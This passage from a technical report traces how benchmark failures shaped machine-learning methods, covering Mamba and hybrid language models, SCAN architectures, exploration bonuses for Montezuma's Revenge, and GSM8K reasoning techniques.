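S4 can't do this because it applies the same $A$ and $B$ to every token, so it writes filler into its state as strongly as anything else. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made $B$, $C$ and the size of each update depend on the current token. With a single number as the state, the simplest version is

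$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

where the model computes the gate $g_t$, between 0 and 1, from the input. If the state is 5 and the input is 9, a gate of 0 leaves the state at 5 and a gate of 1 replaces it with 9. A model whose gate was stuck at 0.5 would end up with 7, which is neither.

Gu and Dao tested the change by swapping only the inner layer. Accuracy on selective copying rose from 18.3% to 97.0% in a plain network, and from 57.0% to 99.7% in H3's architecture. On the induction head task, Mamba was trained on sequences of 256 tokens and had perfect accuracy on sequences of a million.

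Gating was an old idea, and Gu and Dao point out that the gates of earlier recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, are a special case of their mechanism. Designers of state-space models had avoided such gates because the convolution that made training fast no longer works once $B$ changes from token to token. Gu and Dao replaced the convolution with an algorithm that keeps the state in a graphics processor's small, fast memory, so much of their contribution was again to make an old idea fast enough to use.

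Albert Gu and Tri Dao give two motives for Mamba, the computation attention requires and the failure on toy tasks. The iron rule gave them little reason to make up the second, since copying scattered tokens earns little credit. They could still have chosen tasks to illustrate a gate they already had in mind. Mamba also did well on language. With 2.8 billion parameters, it averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense and reading tests, while Pythia, a Transformer with 6.9 billion parameters, averaged 61.7%.

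### Zoology

In the same month, *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) examined where the remaining gap on language came from. It compared 17 models trained on the same text, including Transformers, H3 and two similar designs, Hyena and RWKV. The alternatives to attention still trailed by up to 2.1 points of perplexity.

To find the tokens responsible, Arora and colleagues looked for those that completed a pair already seen in the same text, and counted them as cases of recall. For example, if a text has already mentioned "Hakuna Matata", a model that reads "Hakuna" again can predict "Matata" by recalling the first occurrence. They excluded pairs that appeared more than 1,250 times in the training data, because the model might have memorised them.

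These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average, and there was hardly any gap on the other tokens. On the repeated pairs, a 70-million-parameter Transformer outperformed a Hyena model 20 times its size. Repeated pairs are a rough measure of recall, since a writer may refer back to something in different words.

The result was surprising because H3 and Hyena had already solved associative recall. Arora and colleagues concluded that the old test had been too easy, with one question at the end and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols. Real text requires recall many times and at unpredictable places. In their harder version, the model reads A4 B3 C6 F1 E2 and then has to give the number that followed A, C, F, E and B in turn. They used a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols and sequences of up to 512 symbols. Attention solved the task with vectors of 64 numbers at every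 sequence length, but the alternatives needed vectors about as long as the sequence.

Arora and colleagues then added three attention layers to a simple convolutional model and varied which tokens those layers worked on. The table shows perplexity for models of about 360 million parameters.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
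| Convolutional model | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| With attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| With attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| With attention at all tokens | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

Applying attention at random tokens did not help at this size, but applying it at tokens that had already appeared in the text brought the model almost level with the Transformer. This is strong evidence that the model had lacked recall.

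The same few people did most of this work. Christopher Ré co-authored the HiPPO, S4, H3 and Zoology papers, Albert Gu co-authored HiPPO, S4 and Mamba, and Tri Dao co-authored HiPPO, H3 and Mamba. Arora and colleagues also thank Dao for feedback. This overlap makes it easy to trace how diagnosing a failure led to a fix, but the sequence doesn't show that other groups would have reacted to the same failure in the same way.

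### Hybrids

By late 2026, many openly available language models mixed attention with recurrent layers. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) lists Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, which have three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and Nemotron and Falcon-H1, which use a later version of Mamba. According to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), Falcon-H1 runs the two mechanisms side by side in each block, while Jamba alternates them. On 30 November 2026 the research institute Ai2 released five more hybrids, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

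Researchers give different reasons for combining attention with its alternatives. Fu and colleagues were surprised by how well their H3 hybrid did. Arora and colleagues complain that earlier work never explained why the attention layers were necessary, and cite both recall and efficiency as reasons for their own hybrids. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents its models as small and efficient.

Later researchers give different reasons for the larger models' similar designs. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) and *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describe hybrids as a way to reduce the computing resources that long inputs require. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) says the attention layers compensate for the poor recall of recurrent models, and credits Waleffe and colleagues with showing in 2024 that a few such layers remove much of the deficit. *What Broke & Why* gives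 both reasons. This seems right, because saving resources explains why three layers in four are recurrent, while the need for recall explains why the fourth uses attention. But these are second-hand accounts of the designers' motives, so they are weaker evidence than a statement from the designers would be.

In a Qwen3.5 model with 32 layers, only eight add to the KV cache as the text grows. This saves memory, but the saving is limited because after 768 tokens the cache of those eight layers takes up more memory than the fixed states of the other 24.

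Experiments on trained hybrid models support the recall explanation. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* describes a test in which hybrids read a text and then answered questions with either the cache or the recurrent state wiped. The paper concludes that the recurrent state does not work as a memory the model can look things up in. *Who Asks, Who Answers* reports that the recurrent layers still contribute by building the queries that the attention layers search with.

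Attention may not be the only remedy. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that, in recurrent models of the kind found in these hybrids, the number of pairs a model could recall grew roughly in proportion to the size of its state, whatever the state's layout. But the models learned to use this capacity only when researchers trained them on recall directly, and ordinary training on text did not reliably teach it. Training therefore accounts for some of the recall failure, as it does for much of the Path-X failure.

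### Verdicts

S4 largely fails the precedence test, because HiPPO and the Legendre memory unit are older than the Long Range Arena. Its faster algorithm came after the benchmark, but its inventors attribute that part to how much computation their previous model needed, so the stated motive is mixed. S4 did fix the failure on Path-X, though larger Transformers and better training later fixed it too. Gu's group would very probably have built something similar without the benchmark. The Long Range Arena mattered more for selection and adoption, because it gave an unfamiliar design a result that no rival could match at the time.

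There is much stronger evidence that the toy recall tasks prompted new designs. Fu and colleagues say they designed H3 for two tasks that earlier models had failed, and Gu and Dao give selective copying as a reason for Mamba's gate. Mamba's design fits the failure very well, since changing one layer repaired it. It is harder to show that the failures came before the designs, because each team published the failure and its repair together. Without these tasks, something like Mamba would probably still have appeared, perhaps later, because gates had existed since the 1990s and the computational demands of attention were pushing many groups towards recurrence. Hybrids have recurrent layers because of those demands, and recall failures influenced how much attention their designers kept.

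For designing models, a diagnostic task has some advantages over a broad leaderboard. An average over six tasks can be low for many reasons, whereas a model that is given A4 B3 C6 A and fails to answer 4 is missing a specific operation. The task is small enough for a designer to work out by hand which layer would solve it, as Fu and colleagues did for H3, and to test dozens of variants with little compute. If attention already solves the task, the designer also knows that a solution exists. But the task may leave out whatever makes the real problem hard. H3 scored 99.8% on associative recall, and only a comparison on real text showed that it still had trouble with recall.

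## Specialised fixes for SCAN and Montezuma's Revenge

The recall tests helped to produce layers that many language models now use. SCAN, a set of artificial commands, and Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari video game, exposed failures at least as stark, and each prompted many new methods, but few of these spread far. The architectures developed for SCAN were rarely used elsewhere. The methods for Montezuma's Revenge changed the training rather than the architecture, and were applied to other problems only years later.

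### Familiar words in new combinations

A person who learns the made-up verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that nothing in an ordinary neural network guarantees this ability, which researchers call compositional generalisation. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested modern recurrent networks with SCAN, a benchmark that involves translating simple commands into sequences of actions.

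| Command | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| jump twice | jump, jump |
| jump left | turn left, jump |
| jump opposite left | turn left, turn left, jump |
| jump around right | turn right, jump, and the same three more times |
| look thrice after jump | jump, look, look, look |

SCAN has 13 words and six actions, and its grammar allows 20,910 commands. A network gets credit for a command only if every action in its output sequence is right. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the encoder-decoder networks then common in translation, with and without attention, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

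| What the test commands required | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing special (random split) | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| Sequences of 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it alone | 1.2% |

The difference between "turn left" and "jump" is the most informative result. Even when the training data has no combinations containing "turn left", the action of turning left still appears often, because "walk left" requires it. The action of jumping appears only as the answer to "jump" on its own. The network's vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", but its vector for "jump" was not close to that of any other command, so nothing linked "jump" to the other verbs of its kind. After training on 32 combinations that included "jump", accuracy on the others rose to 88.4%.

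Lake and Baroni suggested training networks on many related tasks or giving them more internal structure. They also warned that special copying mechanisms might solve SCAN but were unlikely to help with other problems.

### Two architectures built for SCAN

Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, took the attention network of Bahdanau and colleagues and divided it into two streams. One stream turns each word into a vector $m_j$ without looking at any other word. The other is a recurrent network that reads the whole command and decides which word matters for the next action. The output depends only on

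$$d_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, m_j$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that the second stream gives to word $j$ when the network chooses action $i$.

Suppose the network has learned "walk twice" and has seen "jump" only by itself. When it reads "jump twice", the second stream describes the first position using only the words around it. These are the same as in "walk twice", so the second stream should again point to the first position twice. The first stream finds "jump" there, and the output is two jumps.

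Russin and colleagues called this design Syntactic Attention. They took the idea from research suggesting that the brain handles grammar and meaning in partly separate systems. Over 25 training runs, the network's median accuracy on the "jump" test was 91.0%, though the mean was only 78.4% because some runs went badly. Accuracy fell when they gave the first stream access to neighbouring words, so the separation seems to be what helped. On longer sequences the network scored 15.2%, which was no improvement.

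Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, built the same regularity into the mathematics of the network. Let $g$ be an operation that swaps "jump" and "run", and also swaps the actions that go with them. The network $f$ must satisfy

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every command $x$. If it answers "run twice" with two runs, it has to answer "jump twice" with two jumps. This network scored 99.1% on the "jump" test but 15.9% on longer sequences. Its designers also had to specify in advance which words and actions could stand in for one another, and that is a large part of what the test was meant to find out.

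### Whether the new architectures worked elsewhere

*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee et al., 2020) tested one of the SCAN architectures on CFQ, a more realistic task in which a model must translate questions about films and people into database queries. CFQ's designers split the questions into training and test sets that use the same grammatical rules about equally often but combine them as differently as possible.

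*Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an architecture called CGPS. It is almost the same as Syntactic Attention, but adds a penalty that makes its results vary less from run to run. Furrer and colleagues compared CGPS with general-purpose networks and with T5, a Transformer that Google had pretrained on ordinary text.

| Model | SCAN, new uses of "jump" | SCAN, longer sequences | CFQ |
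|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.0% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 1.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| CGPS | 98.8% | 20.3% | 7.1% |
| T5, small, no pretraining | 1.4% | 19.4% | 21.4% |
| T5, small, pretrained | 84.1% | 10.9% | 28.0% |
| T5, largest, pretrained | 98.3% | 2.0% | 40.9% |

CGPS did worse on CFQ than any of the general-purpose networks. The comparison was a little unfair, because CGPS assumes that every output symbol comes from some input word, and database queries contain punctuation and keywords that don't. Furrer and colleagues had to add dummy words to the questions to make it run at all. But CGPS also did worse than the LSTM when they split SCAN by the method used for CFQ, scoring 2.0% to the LSTM's 6.1%, and SCAN doesn't have this mismatch between inputs and outputs.

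Pretraining helped on both tasks without any change to the architecture. Furrer and colleagues suspect that it places similar words close together in the model's representations, which would fix the problem Lake and Baroni had found with "jump". However, the pretrained models did worse on longer sequences and scored only 40.9% on CFQ. Two other specialised methods had reached 100% on longer SCAN sequences by 2020, but Furrer and colleagues did not try them on CFQ, which would have required substantial changes to both.

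### Better settings

*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that ordinary Transformers had scored poorly on these tests partly because researchers had set them up badly. Researchers had copied settings from machine translation and stopped training when accuracy on ordinary held-out examples stopped rising. On COGS, a test of turning English sentences into logical formulas, that accuracy reaches 100% early, while accuracy on new combinations is still climbing. Training for longer raised the score from the published 35% to 65%. A few more adjustments brought it to 81%, close to the 83% of the best method at the time.

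To handle longer SCAN sequences, Csordás and colleagues borrowed relative position encoding from existing language models. It represents how far apart two words are instead of where each one stands in the sequence, so the network is less likely to learn that sequences always end by position 22. Accuracy reached 100% when the training set included sequences of up to 26 actions, but only 20% with the original limit of 22.

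*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) had already given a reason for the difference. "Walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions, which is too long for Lake and Baroni's training set. The set therefore has no commands to walk, run, look or jump "around left thrice" or "around right thrice", but about 80% of the test commands include one of these. A network that solved everything else would score about 20%, and several very different networks did score close to that. The test was therefore partly about one missing combination, and not only about length as it had seemed to be, though Lake and Baroni could fairly reply that a person who knows "walk around left" and "thrice" doesn't need to see them together.

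Bastings, Baroni and colleagues had argued earlier, in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to Furrer and colleagues, the 2018 analysis found that each action in SCAN depends very little on the actions before it, which favours simpler networks. The criticism came partly from one of SCAN's creators, Baroni.

The better settings did almost nothing for CFQ, where average accuracy went from 19% to 20%.

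### Prompts and practice

A language model can also solve SCAN without any training on it. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) asked a version of GPT-3 to split each command into smaller ones and then translate those in order, using its earlier answers to help with later ones. A follow-up, *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), gives the example "look around right thrice and walk twice", which the model splits into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".

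This raised accuracy on the longer sequences to 99.7%, compared with 16.2% for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for intermediate steps but does not first split up the command. The method is a scaffold in this report's terms because it left the model unchanged.

The model's test was easier than the one given to the networks of 2017, however. Zhou and colleagues chose their 14 translation examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, and one of their examples of splitting used "look around right thrice and walk", which includes the combination missing from the original training set. They showed that a language model can apply rules that someone has laid out for it, whereas SCAN was meant to test whether a network finds the rules by itself. The method was still far more general than Syntactic Attention, because it also worked on mathematical word problems.

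*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) followed up a suggestion Lake and Baroni had made in 2017, when they introduced SCAN. They trained a standard Transformer on a series of many small tasks in which words changed meaning from task to task. "Jump" might mean walking in one task and looking in another, so the network had to work out the meanings from a few examples supplied with each task instead of memorising them. Its error was below 1% on the SCAN and COGS tests that involve new words and new uses of words. On a similar test with invented words and coloured circles, the network was right about as often as people were (82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for people).

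This is a training method too, and its limits have since become clearer. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the model and got 95.2% on its own benchmark. But accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word inputs to 64.5% on eight-word inputs, although the model had been trained on all those lengths. In another test, they showed the model one rule that reverses the order of its parts and one that keeps it, then had it apply the first, the second and the first again. It never got the whole command right, though it got both parts right 98.8% of the time when tested on them separately. They note that the 2023 paper had also reported failures on longer SCAN sequences.

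### Compositional tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use SCAN and its successors, but now mostly to study data and training. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) reports that success on a SCAN-like grammar depends on how evenly the training data covers the possible combinations. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that more varied training examples raised a Transformer's accuracy on new sentence structures in COGS from about 2% to above 90%. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses SCAN, COGS and CFQ to compare two ways of fine-tuning a language model.

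The specialised architectures have not found wider use. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that the methods with near-perfect scores need either extra data or drastic architectural changes, and that nobody has shown those changes to work at scale beyond these benchmarks.

### Why DQN scored zero

Montezuma's Revenge is a problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games from the screen image. Its neural network predicts how many points will follow from each possible move. The agent usually makes the move with the highest prediction, but sometimes makes a random one in case it finds something better.

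DQN still scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). To earn any points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. Researchers call rewards this infrequent "sparse reward".

Random moves almost never reach the key. The joystick allows 18 different moves, so if reaching the key took only ten exact moves in a row, a random player would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion tries. The real game allows many wasted moves, but reaching the key takes far more than ten. Until the agent finds the key, every reward it receives is 0, so a network that predicts 0 for every move is perfectly accurate and has nothing to learn. A bigger or better-designed network would have had the same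 problem.

### Rewards for novelty

The obvious remedy is to pay the agent for going somewhere new. If $N(s)$ is the number of times it has been in situation $s$, the designer can add a bonus to the game's own reward $r$:

$$r^{+} = r + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns $\beta$ and the hundredth earns a tenth of that, so the agent gets bored with familiar places and moves on. Theorists had long used such counts in small problems where a program can list every situation. In a video game the exact same screen hardly ever comes up twice, so nearly every count would be 1.

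Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, estimated the count instead. They trained a second model to predict how likely each screen was. Let $\rho$ be the probability it gives to a screen before it learns from that screen, and $\rho'$ the probability just afterwards. If the model were simply counting, $\rho$ would be $N/n$ after $n$ screens and $\rho'$ would be $(N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving these for $N$ gives

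$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If the probability rises from 0.0100 to 0.0198, the estimated count is 1, and the screen is almost new. If the probability barely changes, the model must have been trained on many similar screens. The second model generalises, so a familiar room with an enemy in a slightly different place correctly gets a high count.

After 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms in the game's first level, while the same agent without it had visited two.

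Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2018, computes its bonus without probabilities. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes its two networks, a target $T$ with fixed random parameters and a predictor $P$ that learns to match the target's outputs. The predictor becomes more accurate on screens it has often trained on. Its remaining error, $\lVert P(s) - T(s) \rVert^2$, is the bonus. Burda and colleagues reported an average score of about 8,000 points, compared with about 4,700 for an average human player.

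Go-Explore, from Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber, scored far higher by changing how the agent explores. An agent that follows a bonus can fail to find its way back to a promising spot, or die there because it keeps making random moves. Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a coarse thumbnail and stores one saved game for each different thumbnail. It then loads a saved game, plays random moves from there, and saves the game whenever it reaches a new thumbnail. Once it has found a high-scoring route, a neural network learns to follow that route reliably in a version of the game with some randomness. In 2019 it averaged over 43,000 points, or over 650,000 when the team also supplied information such as the room number. Most robots cannot return to a saved state as an emulator can, so the score overstates how much of the general problem Go-Explore solved.

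The fixes for Montezuma's Revenge are mainly training methods. Exploration bonuses change the reward, and Go-Explore changes which experiences the agent learns from, but the network that plays the game can stay the same. Random network distillation adds two networks, but only to calculate the bonus.

### The same bonuses on other games

Each team had combined its bonus with its own learning algorithm, so the scores did not show how much the bonus had contributed. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested several bonuses in the same agent, an improved DQN called Rainbow, in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. The newer bonuses did not significantly improve scores on Montezuma's Revenge or on the full set of seven Atari games that Bellemare and colleagues had identified as hard to explore. On easier games the bonuses could lower the score,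 sometimes below that of an agent that explored only by making occasional random moves.

The result suggests that some of the progress on Montezuma's Revenge came from parts of the agents other than the bonus, or from adjusting the agents to this one game. It doesn't prove that the newer methods were worthless, because a bonus that suits one learning algorithm may not suit Rainbow.

Defenders of this research can say that a poor average over all the games proves little. Only seven of the roughly sixty Atari games in common use are hard to explore, and the rest give points often enough for random moves to find them. Nobody would expect a method for finding rare rewards to help with those. Rewards are often rare outside video games too; a robot learning to open a door, for example, gets no reward for nearly opening it. This seems a good argument that the problem matters, but it does not explain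 why the newer bonuses did no better on the seven hard games.

### Exploration in language models

Researchers recently gained a new reason to care about exploration when they began training language models to reason. If they reward only correct final answers, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, much as DQN learned nothing from a key it never reached.

The Atari methods needed some adapting. *CDE* (2025) reports that counting similar chains of reasoning failed because the method could not tell different ways of reasoning apart, so the paper uses signs of novelty from the model itself. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) rejects random network distillation as too cumbersome because it needs extra networks, and calculates a simpler bonus from the model's hidden states. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) does apply random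 network distillation to those hidden states, and describes it as especially effective for training on mathematical problems.

*From Curiosity to Caution* turns the prediction-error bonus into a penalty. When a program uses an imperfect scoring model to pick the best of several answers, it may choose a strange one that the model has scored too highly. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unfamiliar, so the program can lower its score.

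### Why the fixes stayed specialised

Syntactic Attention solves the "jump" test by treating a word's meaning as independent of the words around it. This holds in SCAN but not in English, where the meaning of a word like "bank" depends on context, which self-attention supplies. Ignoring that context does more harm than good on most language tasks, which is probably why nobody put Syntactic Attention into a large language model.

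Exploration bonuses are different because they address a problem that also occurs elsewhere. But an agent that seeks novelty spends less time on whatever earns points, so researchers whose agents already found rewards had no reason to use the bonuses.

A failure can therefore lead directly to a new design that the rest of the field does not need. The degradation problem affected almost anyone who wanted a very deep network, so the residual shortcut was useful to all of them. SCAN and Montezuma's Revenge, however, isolated their problems so well that a designer could solve the benchmark without solving much else.

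### Verdicts

The SCAN architectures pass the precedence test, since Lake and Baroni published the failure more than a year before Syntactic Attention appeared. Russin and colleagues give that failure as their reason for designing it, though the form of their solution came from neuroscience. The fit is very good for new uses of "jump" and absent for longer sequences. On the counterfactual test, these particular designs would probably not exist without SCAN, because they rely on its peculiarities. However, Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was thirty years old, and somebody would have built a similar test. SCAN therefore led to new architectures as the common account describes, but it did little for their adoption, because pretraining and better settings gave much of the same benefit and worked on more tasks.

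Montezuma's Revenge supports the common account less well, because it mostly prompted new training methods rather than new architectures. DQN's score of zero came before the exploration bonuses of 2016, and adding a bonus took the agent from two rooms to 15, so the failure came first and the fix addressed it. The motive is more mixed, since counting visits was already an established idea in theory and researchers used the game partly to show that it could work on a large problem. Bonuses of some kind would have appeared anyway, but Go-Explore, which relies on saved games, is harder to imagine without an Atari emulator. The game was an unreliable way to select methods, because those that scored best on it did not do best when Ali Taïga and colleagues held the rest of the agent fixed. Some of the ideas are now used by people who train language models, where rare rewards are a common problem.

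## GSM8K and step-by-step reasoning

GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in October 2021, exposed a failure as basic as the one SCAN exposed. Unlike the architectures built for SCAN, which remained confined to that benchmark, the remedies for GSM8K spread to most leading language models. They changed how people prompt, sample from and train a model, but changed its architecture very little. The best known remedy, getting the model to write out its steps, is older than GSM8K.

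### The problems and GPT-3's scores

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired people to write 8,500 problems for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and kept about 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. In one, a kennel has three German shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kilograms, and the solver must work out how much the dogs eat in a week. The answer is (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7, or 147 kilograms.

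The team chose this level because they wanted problems that models got wrong but might soon get right. An existing test called MATH used competition problems, which were so hard for the models of 2021 that progress on it was difficult to measure.

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on 7,500 problems with written solutions. On the kennel problem, the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, left out the number of dogs and answered 56. It solved about 35% of the test problems, according to figures quoted for comparison in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated the trend from smaller versions and estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to reach 80%, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has.

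Multi-step problems are difficult partly because mistakes compound. Cobbe and colleagues argued that a language model, which writes one token at a time, has no way to correct an earlier error. The writer Gwern Branwen illustrates the effect with a toy calculation in *NN Inner Monologue*. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. With five steps, 90% accuracy per step gives 59% overall, and 99% gives 95%. A modest improvement in each step can therefore raise the score substantially.

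### Verifiers

Cobbe and colleagues' own remedy was to train a second model, the verifier, to pick the best of many solutions written by the first. They fine-tuned GPT-3 briefly, had it write 100 solutions to every training problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained the verifier on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the first model writes 100 solutions to each problem, and the program returns the one the verifier scores highest.

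With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so the verifier improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The largest model's score rose from about 35% to 55% with a verifier. The smaller model's accuracy rose with more attempts per problem up to about 400, then fell, probably because a longer search was more likely to turn up a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

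The verifier is a GPT-3 model with two extra parameters that scale and shift its score, so its architecture is almost unchanged.

The paper also includes an early measurement of how much written steps improve accuracy. When the team trained the 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Fine-tuning a model to write out its steps takes thousands of written solutions. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a similar effect without training the model, by putting eight problems with worked solutions before the question. The model followed the examples and worked through the new problem before answering. On GSM8K, this more than doubled the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, compared with a prompt that gave the same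 examples with answers only.

They ran three further tests on another Google model, LaMDA, to find out why the steps helped. In the first, the model wrote only an equation before its answer, which helped little on GSM8K but did help on problems with one or two steps. In the second, it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, which gave it the extra computation without the content. In the third, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. The second and third tests did no better than the ordinary prompt, so the steps seem to have helped because of their content, and only when they came before the answer.

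The method did not help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. The written reasoning of large models was also often poor. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions and found that 46% were almost right, apart from an arithmetic mistake or a missing step, while the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

### Majority voting

Wang and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on chain-of-thought prompting, found that they could use many attempts without training a verifier. Their method, self-consistency, samples 40 solutions and takes the most common final answer:

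$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[a_i = a\big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of the $i$-th solution and $m$ is the number of solutions. Suppose a model tries the kennel problem ten times. Four attempts give 147, two give 56, two give 49, one gives 21 because it leaves out the week, and one gives 105 because it leaves out the bulldogs. Six of the ten attempts are wrong, but 147 still wins the vote. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, voting can work even when the model is usually wrong, as long as the right answers agree and the wrong ones are scattered. If five attempts had left out the dogs, 56 would have won, and more samples would not have corrected the mistake.

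The table shows the GSM8K scores that Wang and colleagues report. The last two rows are for a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had adapted for computer code.

| Model and method | Parameters | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 175 billion | 35% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned, with verifier | 175 billion, and as many again for the verifier | 55% |
| PaLM, chain of thought | 540 billion | 56.5% |
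| PaLM, chain of thought and voting | 540 billion | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 for code, chain of thought | 175 billion | 60.1% |
| GPT-3 for code, chain of thought and voting | 175 billion | 78.0% |

Chain-of-thought prompting narrowly beat the verifier, but it used a model three times the size, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. The effect of voting is much clearer, because the model and the prompt stayed the same. Within months of the estimate that scoring 80% would take $10^{16}$ parameters, a model of GPT-3's size had come within two points of that score.

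Prompting and voting only partly explain that. An earlier code version of GPT-3, which Wang and colleagues list at the same size, scored only 14.6% with the same prompt. The later version was presumably trained better, and this made a larger difference than voting did.

### Who found step-by-step reasoning first

The idea of having a program write out its reasoning for word problems goes back at least to 2017. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with explanations. Standard translation networks did no better on these problems than guessing, so Ling and colleagues built a network that wrote an explanation by choosing among 22 operations, such as adding two numbers or copying a word from the question. It was twice as accurate as the standard networks, and its training failed without the explanations.

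Ling and colleagues' network with 22 operations fits the common account: it was a new architecture that responded to poor results on a mathematics benchmark. Cobbe and colleagues list several other specialised networks for word problems from the next few years, but large pretrained language models soon overtook them. On Ling and colleagues' own test, the code version of GPT-3 reached 52% with the eight-example style of prompt and voting, 14 points above the previous record. The network with 22 operations fell out of use, as the SCAN architectures did, but the written explanation survived.

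Users of GPT-3 rediscovered the idea in the summer of 2020. Many were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model. In a blog post, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), Zachary Robertson described asking GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers one at a time. The model explained the first step badly, recovered after more questions, and then carried out the method in two separate sessions, one to find the next number and one to keep the running total. A reader objected that the person asking the questions in such demonstrations may be doing much of the reasoning. The objection is fair, since Robertson chose each question after seeing the last answer.

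Branwen dates the discovery to July 2020 and says it followed from GPT-3's failures at simple arithmetic such as multiplication, which OpenAI had reported when it introduced the model. A documented failure therefore probably came first, but it was in plain arithmetic, not on GSM8K, which appeared 15 months after the discovery. Branwen was an early promoter of the technique and wrote this account afterwards, but Robertson's post supports the date.

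Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, removed the need for a person to guide the model by adding the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" to a question and letting GPT-3 continue. They argued that a model that must answer with its first token has only one pass through its layers to work out the answer. They suspected this was partly why GPT-3 scored close to guessing on sections of a broad multiple-choice benchmark, so they saw the failure as partly a fault in how people were testing the model. They gave examples but no scores for the method. In one example, GPT-3 went through the steps of squaring 3 and then squaring the result, but got 27 instead of 81.

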